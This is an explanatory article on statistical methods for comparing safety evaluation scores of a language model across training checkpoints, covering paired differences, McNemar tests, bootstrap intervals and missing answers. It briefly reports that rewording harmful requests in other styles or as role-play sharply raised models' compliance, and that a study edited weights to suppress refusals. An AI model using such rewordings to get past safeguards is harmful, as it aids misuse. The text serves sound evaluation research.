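# Comparing safety measurements on the same test items across a model's training stages

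## Scoring the same test items at every training stage

Developers train a large language model in stages, and any stage can change how the model responds to dangerous requests. To measure the change, evaluators give the same test prompts to the copies of the model saved after each stage, then compare the scores prompt by prompt. Comparing only the averages can hide changes. If 12% of responses are unsafe both before and after a stage, the stage may have done nothing, or it may have made the model safer on some prompts and less safe on as many others. Scores on individual prompts can show which happened. Estimating how well the result applies to prompts outside the test set requires statistical analysis.

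### Training stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to imitate example responses to instructions. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during or at the end of a stage.

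Comparing a model across training stages requires its intermediate checkpoints, and many developers release only the final one. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family with public checkpoints from every stage: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on another 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as maths and code, an extension to long documents, and then SFT, DPO and RL. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and worked reasoning, so even the "base" model, the model before SFT, has already been trained on some of the material that people associate with later stages.

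The order of stages also varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows several open models through training and lists the checkpoints available for each. OLMo 2 7B goes through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. Apertus 1.5 8B has RL before DPO and then a final alignment stage, while one branch of OLMo 3 applies RL directly to the base model with no SFT. "The effect of DPO" is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator names the checkpoints before and after it.

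### Two safety measures and a judge

The unsafe rate is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge labels as giving harmful help. Many papers call a similar quantity the attack success rate. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Evaluators need both rates because a model that refused everything would have an unsafe rate of zero but be useless. A single training stage can move the two in opposite directions. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, instruction tuning lowered the attack success rate but raised over-refusal.

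Each measure has its own test items. *SafeEvo* (2026) takes harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench, and harmless ones from XSTest and BeaverTails. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) plots refusals of harmful and harmless prompts side by side over the course of training, so readers can easily see whether a model has learned to tell them apart or just refuses more often in general.

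The judge is the model, classifier or person that labels each response. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, print a full yes/no rubric for this labeling. A response is unsafe if it gives substantive, on-topic help with the harmful request, even if that help is partial. It is safe if it refuses, deflects, warns or answers a harmless version of the question. Tone does not count, so substantive instructions given reluctantly are still unsafe.

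The score depends heavily on the choice of judge. Latif and colleagues used two public sets of harmful requests, AILuminate and SORRY-Bench. On AILuminate, the small open model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had an unsafe rate of 15.5% with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge and 4.9% with the classifier Llama Guard 2. On SORRY-Bench, its rate was 12.3% with the Claude judge and 28.2% with the benchmark's own judge. The choice of judge could also change the order of models. On SORRY-Bench, GPT-5.5 looked safer than Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct under the Claude judge (3.4% against 5.7%) but less safe under the benchmark's judge (17.0% against 13.1%).

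Evaluators should therefore use one judge, with one rubric, for all the checkpoints they compare. A shared judge can still mismeasure changes between checkpoints. If it detects refusals by searching for stock phrases, and DPO changes how the model words its refusals, the measured refusal rate will change even if the model refuses just as often. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) guards against this by scoring the same SFT and DPO responses twice, once with a detector that matches strings and once with WildGuard, a classifier trained to judge what the response means.

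Missing answers can also distort the comparison, especially for models that write out their reasoning first and sometimes reach the length limit before they answer. In the study by Latif and colleagues, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a recorded answer to only 765 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts. Of those answers, 140 (18.3%) were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the rate to 11.7%, even though the model refused no more often. The same error could easily affect a comparison between two stages. If RL makes the reasoning longer and more responses hit the length limit, the unsafe rate can fall without the model becoming safer. Latif and colleagues therefore report the share of recorded answers next to the unsafe rate. They also label the visible reasoning separately from the final answer, since a response that ends in a refusal can still contain harmful instructions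 in its reasoning.

### From a table of labels to a net change

With the measure and the judge settled, the data form a table with one row per item and one column per checkpoint. An item is one test prompt, and every checkpoint receives the same one. Here are five invented rows for harmful requests, where 1 means unsafe and 0 means safe:

| Item | Base | SFT | DPO | RL | DPO minus SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
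| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column holds the paired difference, which is an item's score at the later stage minus its score at the earlier stage. The net change is the average of the paired differences, and it always equals the difference between the two column averages, so pairing does not change the estimate itself. In these five rows, the net change from SFT to DPO is zero, although items 2 and 3 both changed.

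Latif and colleagues scored twelve OLMo 3 checkpoints on 1,200 AILuminate prompts and 436 SORRY-Bench prompts. A loading error removed four of SORRY-Bench's 440 base prompts, but the same four were missing for every OLMo checkpoint, so the remaining prompts could still be paired. When two checkpoints are missing different items, a paired analysis has to keep only the items with a valid label for both, which can shift the rates slightly. Latif and colleagues also gave the base model a raw completion template and the later checkpoints their chat templates, a difference that is hard to avoid. The step from Base to SFT therefore changes the template around the request as well as the weights.

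For yes/no labels, every item falls into one of four cells when an evaluator compares two stages. Write *a* for the number of items unsafe at both stages, *b* for those that went from safe to unsafe, *c* for those that went from unsafe to safe, and *d* for those safe at both. (The letters are not standard. Latif and colleagues use *b* and *c* the other way round.) With *n* items in total:

- net change = (*b* − *c*) / *n*
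- flip rate = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

A flip is an item whose label differs between the two stages, in either direction. The net change is the rate of flips in one direction minus the rate in the other, and the flip rate is the sum of the two, so a small net change can occur with almost any flip rate.

Take an invented example, in which an evaluator scores 1,000 harmful requests after SFT and again after DPO:

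| | Unsafe after DPO | Safe after DPO | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe after SFT** | *a* = 82 | *c* = 38 | 120 |
| **Safe after SFT** | *b* = 40 | *d* = 840 | 880 |
| **Total** | 122 | 878 | 1,000 |

The unsafe rate rises from 12.0% to 12.2%, a net change of (40 − 38) / 1,000, or +0.2 percentage points. But 78 of the 1,000 requests changed label, a flip rate of 7.8%. These counts do not show whether the 40 and the 38 are different kinds of request.

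### Why pairing reduces the error

Whether +0.2 points is distinguishable from zero depends on its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the value it estimates. The two ways to calculate the standard error here give quite different answers.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applied the argument to language-model evaluations, using long-established statistics. Miller treats the items in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of possible items. If A is an item's score at the earlier stage and B is its score at the later stage, the paired difference is B − A. If the *n* items are independent draws, the variance of the average difference is the variance of a single difference divided by *n*.

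The variance of a single difference follows from expanding a square. Let *u* be the distance of an item's A score from the average of A, and *v* the distance of its B score from the average of B. Then

(*v* − *u*)² = *u*² + *v*² − 2*uv*.

Averaged over items, *u*² gives Var A, *v*² gives Var B, and *uv* gives the covariance, Cov(A, B), which is positive when items that score high at one stage tend to score high at the other. Hence

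variance of the net change = (Var A + Var B − 2 Cov(A, B)) / *n*.

When both checkpoints face the same requests, differences in how nasty the requests are cancel item by item, and the covariance term accounts for this. An analyst who treats the two stages as independent samples leaves that term out. This would be right if each checkpoint had faced its own random set of requests, because some of the difference between the averages would then come from one set being nastier than the other.

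If the two stages have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance by one minus the correlation between the two columns. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language summary of Miller's paper, reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models' question scores on popular tests. Pairing would then remove between 30% and 70% of the variance, and it requires only that the item-level scores be kept. Miller's worked example, with a correlation of 0.5, gives a reduction of one third, but by the formula it should be one half. Scores from successive checkpoints of a single model are probably at least as correlated as scores from unrelated models, though this is a guess until someone counts the flips. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that two perfectly correlated columns can have a paired variance of zero.

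For yes/no labels the formula needs only the two flip counts. A paired difference can be +1, −1 or 0. Its average is (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Its square is 1 for every flip and 0 for everything else, so the average square is (*b* + *c*)/*n*. A variance is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by *n* once more gives the variance of the net change:

squared standard error = [(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²] / *n*.

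(Some software divides by *n* − 1 at one point instead of *n*, which makes no visible difference with 1,000 items.)

In the invented example, the variance of the labels is 0.120 × 0.880 = 0.1056 after SFT and 0.122 × 0.878 = 0.1071 after DPO. If we treat the stages as independent samples, the squared standard error of the difference is the sum of these variances divided by 1,000, which is 0.000213, and the standard error is about 1.46 percentage points. With pairing, the squared standard error is (0.078 − 0.002²) / 1,000 = 0.000078, and the standard error is about 0.88 percentage points.

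The covariance explains the gap. Of the 1,000 requests, 8.2% were unsafe at both stages, whereas two unrelated columns with the same averages would share only 0.120 × 0.122, or about 1.5%. The covariance is the difference, roughly 0.067, and the correlation between the columns works out at 0.63. To get down to 0.88 points without pairing, the evaluator would need about 2.7 times as many requests at each stage. This is not an exotic figure. Across 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard, Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, found that a paired analysis needed fewer items than an unpaired one by a median factor of 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula in Miller's paper assumes paired data.)

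Readers therefore cannot calculate the paired standard error from the two published averages. Rates of 12.0% and 12.2% could mean that 120 requests were unsafe at both stages and only two changed, both to unsafe, which would give a standard error of 0.14 points. They could also mean that no request was unsafe at both stages, with 122 changing to unsafe and 120 to safe. The standard error would then be 1.56 points, which is larger than the unpaired one because the covariance is negative. Pairing therefore does not always reduce the standard error, but it always uses the actual covariance in the data. A developer who publishes only one average per stage leaves out information that readers need to judge the change. Releasing the item-level labels, or at least *b* and *c* for each pair of stages, would provide it.

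A table with four checkpoints contains six possible pairs. Analysts can apply the paired formula to each pair or fit one statistical model to the whole table. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, fits one model with a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each question. This method reproduces Miller's paired estimate when there are only two language models, and it extends to any number of them.

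### What the interval refers to

A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, if the normal approximation is good enough. The paired bootstrap and the exact McNemar test are alternatives. In the invented example, the paired interval runs from about −1.5 to +1.9 points, and the unpaired one from −2.7 to +3.1.

That interval describes how the change would vary if the evaluator had drawn other requests of the same kind and given them to the same two checkpoints. On these 1,000 requests, with these responses and labels, the change is +0.2 points, with no uncertainty. Kotawala notes that without a wider population of prompts, the gap on these items is a fixed quantity and needs no hypothesis test.

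Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *New Report*, NIST's summary of their work, calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the broader universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also have to allow for the selection of the questions. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. The wider interval is the right one for most safety claims, because they concern the broader universe of requests a deployed model may receive.

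The interval is calculated with the checkpoints held fixed, so it does not include the variation from retraining with a different random seed. It also does not correct for the judge's errors. When each item has only one response per checkpoint, the label partly reflects chance variation in that response. Measuring that variation separately requires repeated responses to the same item at each checkpoint.

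Miller's population of items "of the same kind" is hypothetical. In practice, it means whatever items the test's writers would have gone on to write by the same method, and rewording alone can take a request outside it. When Latif and colleagues rewrote the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 different styles, the rate at which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled them rose from 13.1% on the original wording to 91.5% in the most effective style. An interval of one or two percentage points around a change measured on plainly worded requests does not account for a shift of that size.

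## Paired tests and bootstrap intervals

The paired interval in the invented example, −1.5 to +1.9 points, comes from a formula that assumes the net change is normally distributed. That assumption is reasonable with 78 flips but doubtful with five. The exact McNemar test avoids it. The paired bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling, which makes it easier to handle repeated responses, related prompts or several stages at once.

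### A fair-coin test on the flips

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the test in 1947 for comparing two percentages measured on the same people. It uses only the items whose label changed. If a training stage leaves the unsafe rate unchanged in the wider population of requests, an item that flips is as likely to go from safe to unsafe as the reverse, so the *b* + *c* flips behave like tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as lopsided as the one observed.

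In the invented example, 40 requests became unsafe and 38 became safe. The only more even split of 78 tosses is 39 to 39, which a fair coin produces about 9% of the time. Every other split is at least as lopsided as 40 to 38, so p is about 0.91. For p to fall below 0.05, the split would have to reach 49 to 29, a net change of 2 percentage points. In general, if X is the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses,

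p = min(1, 2 × P(X ≤ min(*b*, *c*))).

The 922 requests that kept their label do not affect the p-value. It would be the same if the 78 flips had come from 100,000 requests, although the net change would be a hundred times smaller. Reports should therefore give the net change and its interval alongside the p-value. A high p-value is also weak evidence that nothing changed, because a test with few flips has little chance of detecting a change.

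Latif and colleagues gave 200 maths problems to VibeThinker-3B and to a version they had tuned with reinforcement learning. The original solved 186 and the tuned version 176. They differed on 22 problems, 16 solved only by the original and 6 only by the tuned version. The exact test gives p = 0.052. An unpaired test on the same totals gives p = 0.088, because it ignores that both versions answered the same problems.

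McNemar's original test divides *b* − *c* by the square root of *b* + *c* and compares the result with a normal distribution. The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. Because flips come in whole numbers, the exact p-value can take only certain values, which makes the test conservative. Five flips in the same direction give p = 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so a comparison needs at least six flips to reach p < 0.05.

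The exact test does not give an interval for the net change, so it is often paired with the score interval that Tango published in 1998. For each candidate value of the true change, the analyst calculates the standard error that the observed change would have if that value were correct. The interval contains every candidate value that differs from the observed change by no more than 1.96 times that standard error. When the candidate value is zero, the calculation reduces to McNemar's original test. For the invented example, Tango's interval runs from about −1.6 to +2.0 points, almost the same as the interval from the normal formula.

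### Resampling the items

The bootstrap uses the test set as a stand-in for the population it came from. Drawing new test sets from the old one, with replacement, imitates drawing new test sets from the population. The spread of the recomputed changes then estimates how far the original estimate might have strayed. For a table with one row per item and one column per checkpoint, the procedure is:

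1. Draw *n* item identifiers at random with replacement. Some items will appear twice or more, and others will not appear.
2. For each identifier drawn, copy the item's whole row, with its score at every stage.
3. Average each column of the new table and compute every change of interest.
4. Repeat the first three steps some 10,000 times and store the changes each time.
5. For each change, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the stored values as the ends of the 95% interval.

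In the invented example with 1,000 requests, this gives an interval of about −1.5 to +1.9 points. Drawing more resamples makes the endpoints vary less between runs, but it does not narrow the interval, because the number of test items stays the same.

Suppose one draw from the five-row table of invented labels gives the identifiers 2, 5, 2, 4 and 1. Item 2 then appears twice and item 3 is left out.

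| | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe rate, original five items | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Unsafe rate, this resample | 80% | 20% | 60% | 20% |

In the original table, the changes are −40 points from Base to SFT, zero from SFT to DPO, −20 from DPO to RL and −60 overall from Base to RL. In the resample, they are −60, +40, −40 and −60. All four resampled values come from the same draw, so the three steps add up to the overall change, as they do in the original table. If the analyst ran a separate bootstrap for each comparison, the steps would not add up to the overall change because they would come from different resamples.

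A joint draw also preserves the dependence between changes. The SFT column enters the Base-to-SFT change with a plus sign and the SFT-to-DPO change with a minus sign, so an item that gets an unsafe response at SFT by chance makes the first change look worse and the next one look better. Adding the variances of the steps as if they were independent would therefore give the wrong uncertainty for the change from first to last. With joint resampling, the analyst can get that uncertainty from the stored first-to-last values.

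It is easy to resample the items separately for SFT and DPO by mistake. This breaks the pairing, even though the code runs and the estimate looks right. In the invented example, the interval would widen to the unpaired one, roughly −2.7 to +3.1 points.

### Repeated responses, related requests and fixed benchmarks

The procedure assumes that each item has one score and that the items are unrelated. Many safety tests violate at least one of these assumptions, and in those cases the fix is to change what is resampled.

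When a checkpoint answers each request several times, the analyst should first average the labels within each request. Latif and colleagues did this in a test of four versions of VibeThinker-3B, with 200 harmful requests and eight responses per request from each version, which gave averages such as 3/8. Their bootstrap resampled requests, keeping all of a request's responses from all four versions together. The exact McNemar test does not apply to fractions like 3/8, so the bootstrap is the more natural choice. They also calculated an approximate p-value by finding the share of resampled differences at or above zero and the share at or below zero, then doubling the smaller share. With 5,000 resamples, such a p-value moves in steps of 0.0004, so they reported the smallest ones as "< 0.001" and never as zero.

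Repeated responses reduce a kind of noise that pairing cannot. Let *p*ᴬ and *p*ᴮ be an item's true chances of an unsafe response at the earlier and later stages. If each checkpoint answers *K* times, then

variance of the net change = [Var(*p*ᴮ − *p*ᴬ) + (average of *p*ᴬ(1 − *p*ᴬ) + average of *p*ᴮ(1 − *p*ᴮ)) / *K*] / *n*.

Pairing affects only the first term. The second term comes from randomness in the individual responses, which is independent between the two checkpoints and shrinks only as *K* grows. For a single model with item difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1, Miller calculates that going from one response per item to two cuts the variance by a third, and going to six cuts it by five ninths. No number of responses could cut it by more than two thirds. After a handful of responses per request, adding new requests usually helps more than sampling more responses to old ones.

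The corresponding error is to treat the 200 × 8 labels as 1,600 items. Miller warns against pooling them because eight responses to one request are not eight independent draws from the population of requests. In the worst case, a checkpoint gives the same kind of response all eight times, and the pooled standard error is too small by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Requests can also come in families, such as one harmful request in 20 wordings or ten languages. If a training stage teaches the model to refuse that request, its responses to many of the wordings may change from compliance to refusal together. A McNemar test treats each change as an independent result, although together they are closer to a single result. The bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole families with replacement and keeping every member of each family drawn.

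A formula can do the same job. Let *D* be an item's paired difference and *D̄* the average of the differences. Miller gives a clustered standard error that amounts to summing *D* − *D̄* within each family, squaring each family's total, adding the squares, dividing by *n*² and taking the square root. If the differences within a family tend to fall on the same side of *D̄*, their deviations add up before they are squared, and the standard error grows.

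The correction can be large. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points for an Anthropic model, which is 3.05 times the 0.44 from the formula that treats questions as independent. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, and only 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. These ratios are for a single model's score. For a net change, the correction depends on how alike the *differences* are within a family. Pairing may have removed much of the resemblance, because a passage that is hard at both stages contributes little to the difference. The ratio for a change could therefore be much smaller than three, but the evaluator has to calculate it.

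If every family has *m* members and the differences within a family have correlation *r*, the variance is about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the items were unrelated. For example, 440 requests in 21 wordings each make 9,240 items. Even a correlation of 0.2 multiplies the variance by five, so the test is only as precise as one with about 1,850 unrelated items. Adding requests would improve the precision much more than adding wordings, which would barely help. The title of *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026), a paper on planning the precision of evaluations, reflects the same point.

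Benchmarks and harm categories need different treatment when the designer has fixed them in advance. If a pooled score always combines 1,200 prompts from AILuminate with 436 from SORRY-Bench, every resample should draw the same number from each. A resample with 1,250 and 386 would change the test's fixed mix. The effect is often slight. Suppose the 1,000 invented requests came from two benchmarks of 500, with all 40 moves to unsafe in one and all 38 moves to safe in the other. Even in this extreme case, drawing within benchmarks would lower the standard error only from 0.88 to 0.85 points. An evaluator who wants to generalize to new kinds of harm would treat the categories as a sample and draw whole ones, while one who cares about the listed categories would keep them all and draw items within each.

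### Small test sets and few flips

Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for most evaluations. The central limit theorem implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normal, so the standard formula gives the same interval without resampling. Miller makes an exception for complicated sampling schemes or estimators.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that many tests are too small for the central limit theorem to be reliable. They advise against using either the theorem or the bootstrap on small tests. They measured coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. This requires knowing the true value, so they simulated the data. In each experiment they drew 100 true success rates and, for each rate, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items),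 for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated the experiments with five random seeds. Their bootstrap used 10,000 resamples.

For a single model with 100 items, the intervals from the central limit theorem covered the true rate 92.5% of the time, a fairly mild shortfall. But that figure is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and safety tests mostly produce rates near 0. With 100 items and a true unsafe rate of 5%, the intervals' coverage, calculated from the binomial formula, is only about 88%. A developer with a mostly safe model and a small test can therefore expect coverage below 92.5%.

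Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons by drawing two models' success rates independently and generating pairs of labels, with a mostly positive correlation between the models' item scores. In small samples, every method they tested except the Bayesian ones fell well short of the nominal coverage, though they show this only in plots and give no coverage figures in the text. These simulations differ from comparisons of training stages, because two independent rates between 0 and 1 differ by 33 percentage points on average, whereas successive checkpoints often differ by a few. In further simulations with fixed true rates, the paired interval from the central limit theorem had very similar coverage to the Bayesian one when the rates were equal. The Bayesian interval had better coverage as the gap between the rates widened, so the case against the ordinary paired interval is weakest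 when the two stages are alike.

Bootstrap intervals did no better than intervals based on the central limit theorem. Bowyer and colleagues conclude that they contain the true value too rarely and are wider than necessary for the coverage they achieve. Resampling cannot restore kinds of item that a small test happened to miss. For a single rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. For a paired change, they recommend a Bayesian calculation. The analyst draws thousands of candidate triples from a prior, each consisting of a success rate for each model and a correlation between them, and weights each triple by the probability that it would produce the four observed cell counts. The analyst then resamples the triples according to their weights and takes the interval from the percentiles of the difference between the two rates.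 The suggested prior gives very little weight to a near-perfect correlation, which is roughly what two checkpoints a few training steps apart would have, so it could affect the interval when the test has few items.

The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Miller's argument assumes a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the central limit theorem for benchmarks with thousands of examples. They decline to name a threshold, although their title warns against the method below "a few hundred datapoints". When comparing training stages, the number of items may be the wrong measure of sample size. Most paired differences are zero and only the flips show the direction of change, so a test of 1,000 items with five flips is a small sample for this purpose.

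Three invented cases show what happens as the flips run out. Changes and intervals are in percentage points.

| | 1,000 items: 40 to unsafe, 38 to safe | 200 items: 5 to unsafe, 0 to safe | 200 items: no flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net change | +0.2 | +2.5 | 0 |
| Normal formula | −1.5 to +1.9 | +0.3 to +4.7 | 0 to 0 |
| Paired bootstrap | −1.5 to +1.9 | +0.5 to +5.0 | 0 to 0 |
| Tango interval | −1.6 to +2.0 | +0.6 to +5.7 | −1.9 to +1.9 |
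| Exact McNemar p | 0.91 | 0.06 | 1 |

With 78 flips, the choice of method hardly matters. With five, all three intervals exclude zero, but the exact test does not reach significance, which it cannot do with fewer than six flips. Neither result is clearly wrong, because the exact test is very cautious with so few flips and the intervals rely on an approximation that becomes less reliable. An honest report would give the counts, five flips in one direction and none in the other, and leave the conclusion open.

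The last column holds the most dangerous result. If no item flipped, every resample also contains no flips, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues show the same collapse for single models on a maths competition with 15 questions, when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. The interval has zero width only because the data contain no variation to resample, though it looks like certainty. If 1.5% of requests in the population would flip, a test of 200 would still show no flips about 5% of the time. Tango's interval allows for a change of nearly two percentage points in either direction, which much better describes what we can conclude from 200 unchanged labels.

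Small counts also arise inside large benchmarks. AILuminate's 1,200 public prompts cover 12 types of hazard, and SORRY-Bench has 44 categories with ten prompts each. An analyst who breaks a result down by category will soon have only a handful of flips to analyze, even if the full test is large enough for any method.

### Qwen3 with thinking off and on

Latif and colleagues provide a worked example on real data. They compare two ways of running a model instead of two training stages, but the statistics are the same. They used Qwen3, a family of open models with a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before answering. They ran four model sizes with the switch off and on, without changing the weights, and collected one response per condition to each of 1,636 harmful prompts from AILuminate and SORRY-Bench.

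For each size, they matched the answers by prompt, ran the exact McNemar test, and drew 20,000 bootstrap resamples within each benchmark. The change below is the result with thinking on minus the result with thinking off, in percentage points.

| Size | Unsafe, off | Unsafe, on | Paired prompts | Paired change | 95% bootstrap interval | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | 1,607 | +6.16 | +3.86 to +8.40 | < 0.001 |
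| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | 1,624 | +9.24 | +7.08 to +11.39 | < 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | 1,604 | +3.18 | +1.50 to +4.86 | < 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | 1,626 | +1.72 | +0.06 to +3.44 | 0.0535 |

At 4B, a reader who looked only at the two separate rates would probably miss the change. Their Wilson intervals, calculated from the published counts, overlap, running from 14.7% to 18.3% with thinking off and from 17.1% to 20.9% with thinking on. An unpaired interval for the difference runs from about −0.1 to +5.2 points, which includes zero. The paired interval, which uses the item-level labels, excludes zero by a wide margin, and p is below 0.001.

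Overlap between separate intervals is a poor test even without pairing. Two equally wide 95% intervals from independent samples that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006. Researchers still compare checkpoints this way. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of several models to suppress refusals, fine-tuned the edited models, and measured refusals of 100 harmful prompts along the way. Most of the gaps were wide enough for any method to detect. But SOLAR-10.7B refused 60% of the prompts before the edit and 62% after the edit and SFT. Fine-tuning left the weight edit almost intact, but Glass and colleagues describe the result as a complete reversal toward the original behavior and note that the two intervals overlap. With 100 prompts and no pairing, an interval for the difference would run from roughly −12 to +16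 points. A paired analysis of the same labels might have narrowed it considerably.

At 8B, the Qwen3 result depends on the method. The bootstrap interval lies just above zero, but the exact p-value is just above 0.05. Latif and colleagues report both and do not count the result as significant. They give no flip counts, but a net change of 28 answers and a p-value of 0.0535 imply about 196 flips, roughly 112 to unsafe and 84 to safe. McNemar's original formula would then give 28/√196 = 2.0 and a p-value of 0.046, which agrees with the bootstrap. The disagreement seems to arise only because the exact test is more conservative. An analyst who tries both methods and reports only the significant result will find too many changes, so analysts should choose the method before seeing the results. Testing several model sizes raises a similar problem, which calls for a correction for multiple comparisons.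 The number of flips is perhaps more interesting than the significance result, since an estimated 12% of the answers changed label to produce a net change of 1.7 points.

### Prompts without an answer

The Qwen3 table has fewer than 1,636 paired prompts because some responses, nearly all of them with thinking on, have no final answer. The paired result describes only the prompts that the model answers in both conditions, and these prompts may differ from the rest.

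Here the excluded prompts were much more likely than average to draw an unsafe answer with thinking off. At 0.6B, every prompt has an answer with thinking off, but 29 lack one with thinking on. The published counts imply that 21 of those 29 prompts (72%) drew an unsafe answer with thinking off, against 47% of all prompts. At 4B, 31 prompts lack a thinking-on answer, and about half of them drew an unsafe answer with thinking off, against 16% of all prompts. This explains why the paired change at 4B (+3.2 points) is larger than the difference between the two separate rates (+2.5 points). The paired change excludes these prompts from both conditions, while the separate rates exclude them only from the thinking-on condition.

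A simple check is to fill in the missing labels in the most and least favorable ways. At 4B, counting every missing thinking-on answer as safe and the one missing thinking-off answer as unsafe gives a change of +2.1 points. Reversing both assumptions gives +4.1. At 0.6B, the range is +4.8 to +6.5. The change is positive throughout both ranges, although they do not include sampling error. The ranges are narrow because at least 98% of the prompts have an answer in every condition. If a third of the answers were missing, as they were for VibeThinker-3B on AILuminate, the range would be too wide to support a conclusion.

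Another way to keep nearly all the prompts, which Latif and colleagues also use, is to count a response as unsafe if either the visible reasoning or the final answer contains harmful help. This gives a label even when the answer is missing. On this measure, the unsafe rate is higher with thinking on at every model size, by 5.2 points at 8B to 13.4 points at 1.7B, with p below 10⁻⁷ in each case. This measure differs from the answer rate because harmful content can appear in two places with thinking on but only one with thinking off. It is the right measure if users can read the reasoning, but a poor substitute for the answer rate if they cannot.

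Missing answers also affect tests of ability. In the maths comparison, the tuned model gave no final answer on 14 of the 16 problems that only the original solved, so much of its apparent loss of ability was a failure to finish. Evaluators who compare two stages should therefore publish the number of missing answers at each stage along with *b* and *c*, so that readers can calculate the range.

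## How opposing changes cancel in an average

Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 requests in the invented example ask for harmful help directly, while the other 400 wrap it in role-play, for instance by asking the model to write as a chemist in a novel. The 78 flips between SFT and DPO could then divide like this, with changes and intervals in percentage points:

| Requests | Items | To unsafe | To safe | Net change | 95% interval |
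|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 600 | 4 | 34 | −5.0 | −7.0 to −3.0 |
| Role-play | 400 | 36 | 4 | +8.0 | +5.0 to +11.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 38 | +0.2 | −1.5 to +1.9 |

DPO made this model safer on direct requests and less safe on role-play. Both changes are about five standard errors from zero, yet the overall unsafe rate hardly moves.

### The average as a weighted sum

The total follows from adding up the paired differences one subgroup at a time. Let subgroup *g* have *n*ᵍ items and a net change of its own, Δᵍ. Its paired differences add up to *n*ᵍ × Δᵍ. Adding these sums over all subgroups and dividing by the number of items *n* gives

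net change = sum over subgroups of (*n*ᵍ / *n*) × Δᵍ.

The change in the average is the sum of each subgroup's change multiplied by its share of the items. In the example, 0.6 × (−5.0) + 0.4 × (+8.0) = −3.0 + 3.2 = +0.2. This calculation is exact for any way of dividing the test, provided each item belongs to exactly one subgroup and the checkpoints are tested on the same items. If the DPO checkpoint had been tested on a larger share of role-play requests than the SFT checkpoint, the average could have moved even if neither subgroup's result had changed.

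*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to a different task, in which language models predict the type of the next turn in a conversation, such as a question or a suggestion. Each prompt included four labeled examples. In one condition, the examples could come from the same conversation, and they then usually included the turn just before the target. Copying that turn's label is correct only when the next turn has the same type. In a collection of recorded meetings, 23.2% of turns repeated the previous type. On a sample of turns where the type changed, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrongly predicted the previous type 10.2% of the time with examples from other meetings, and 33.6% of the time when examples could come from the same meeting. Its overall accuracy still rose by about 3.6 points, because the gains on repeated types outweighed the losses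 where the type changed.

### Cancellation between items, subgroups, stages and measures

Cancellation between items is the most basic form, and it occurs whenever *b* and *c* are both above zero. It also occurs within subgroups. Among the direct requests, 4 turned unsafe while 34 turned safe. A finer division might or might not reveal what those 4 have in common, and some flips happen by chance.

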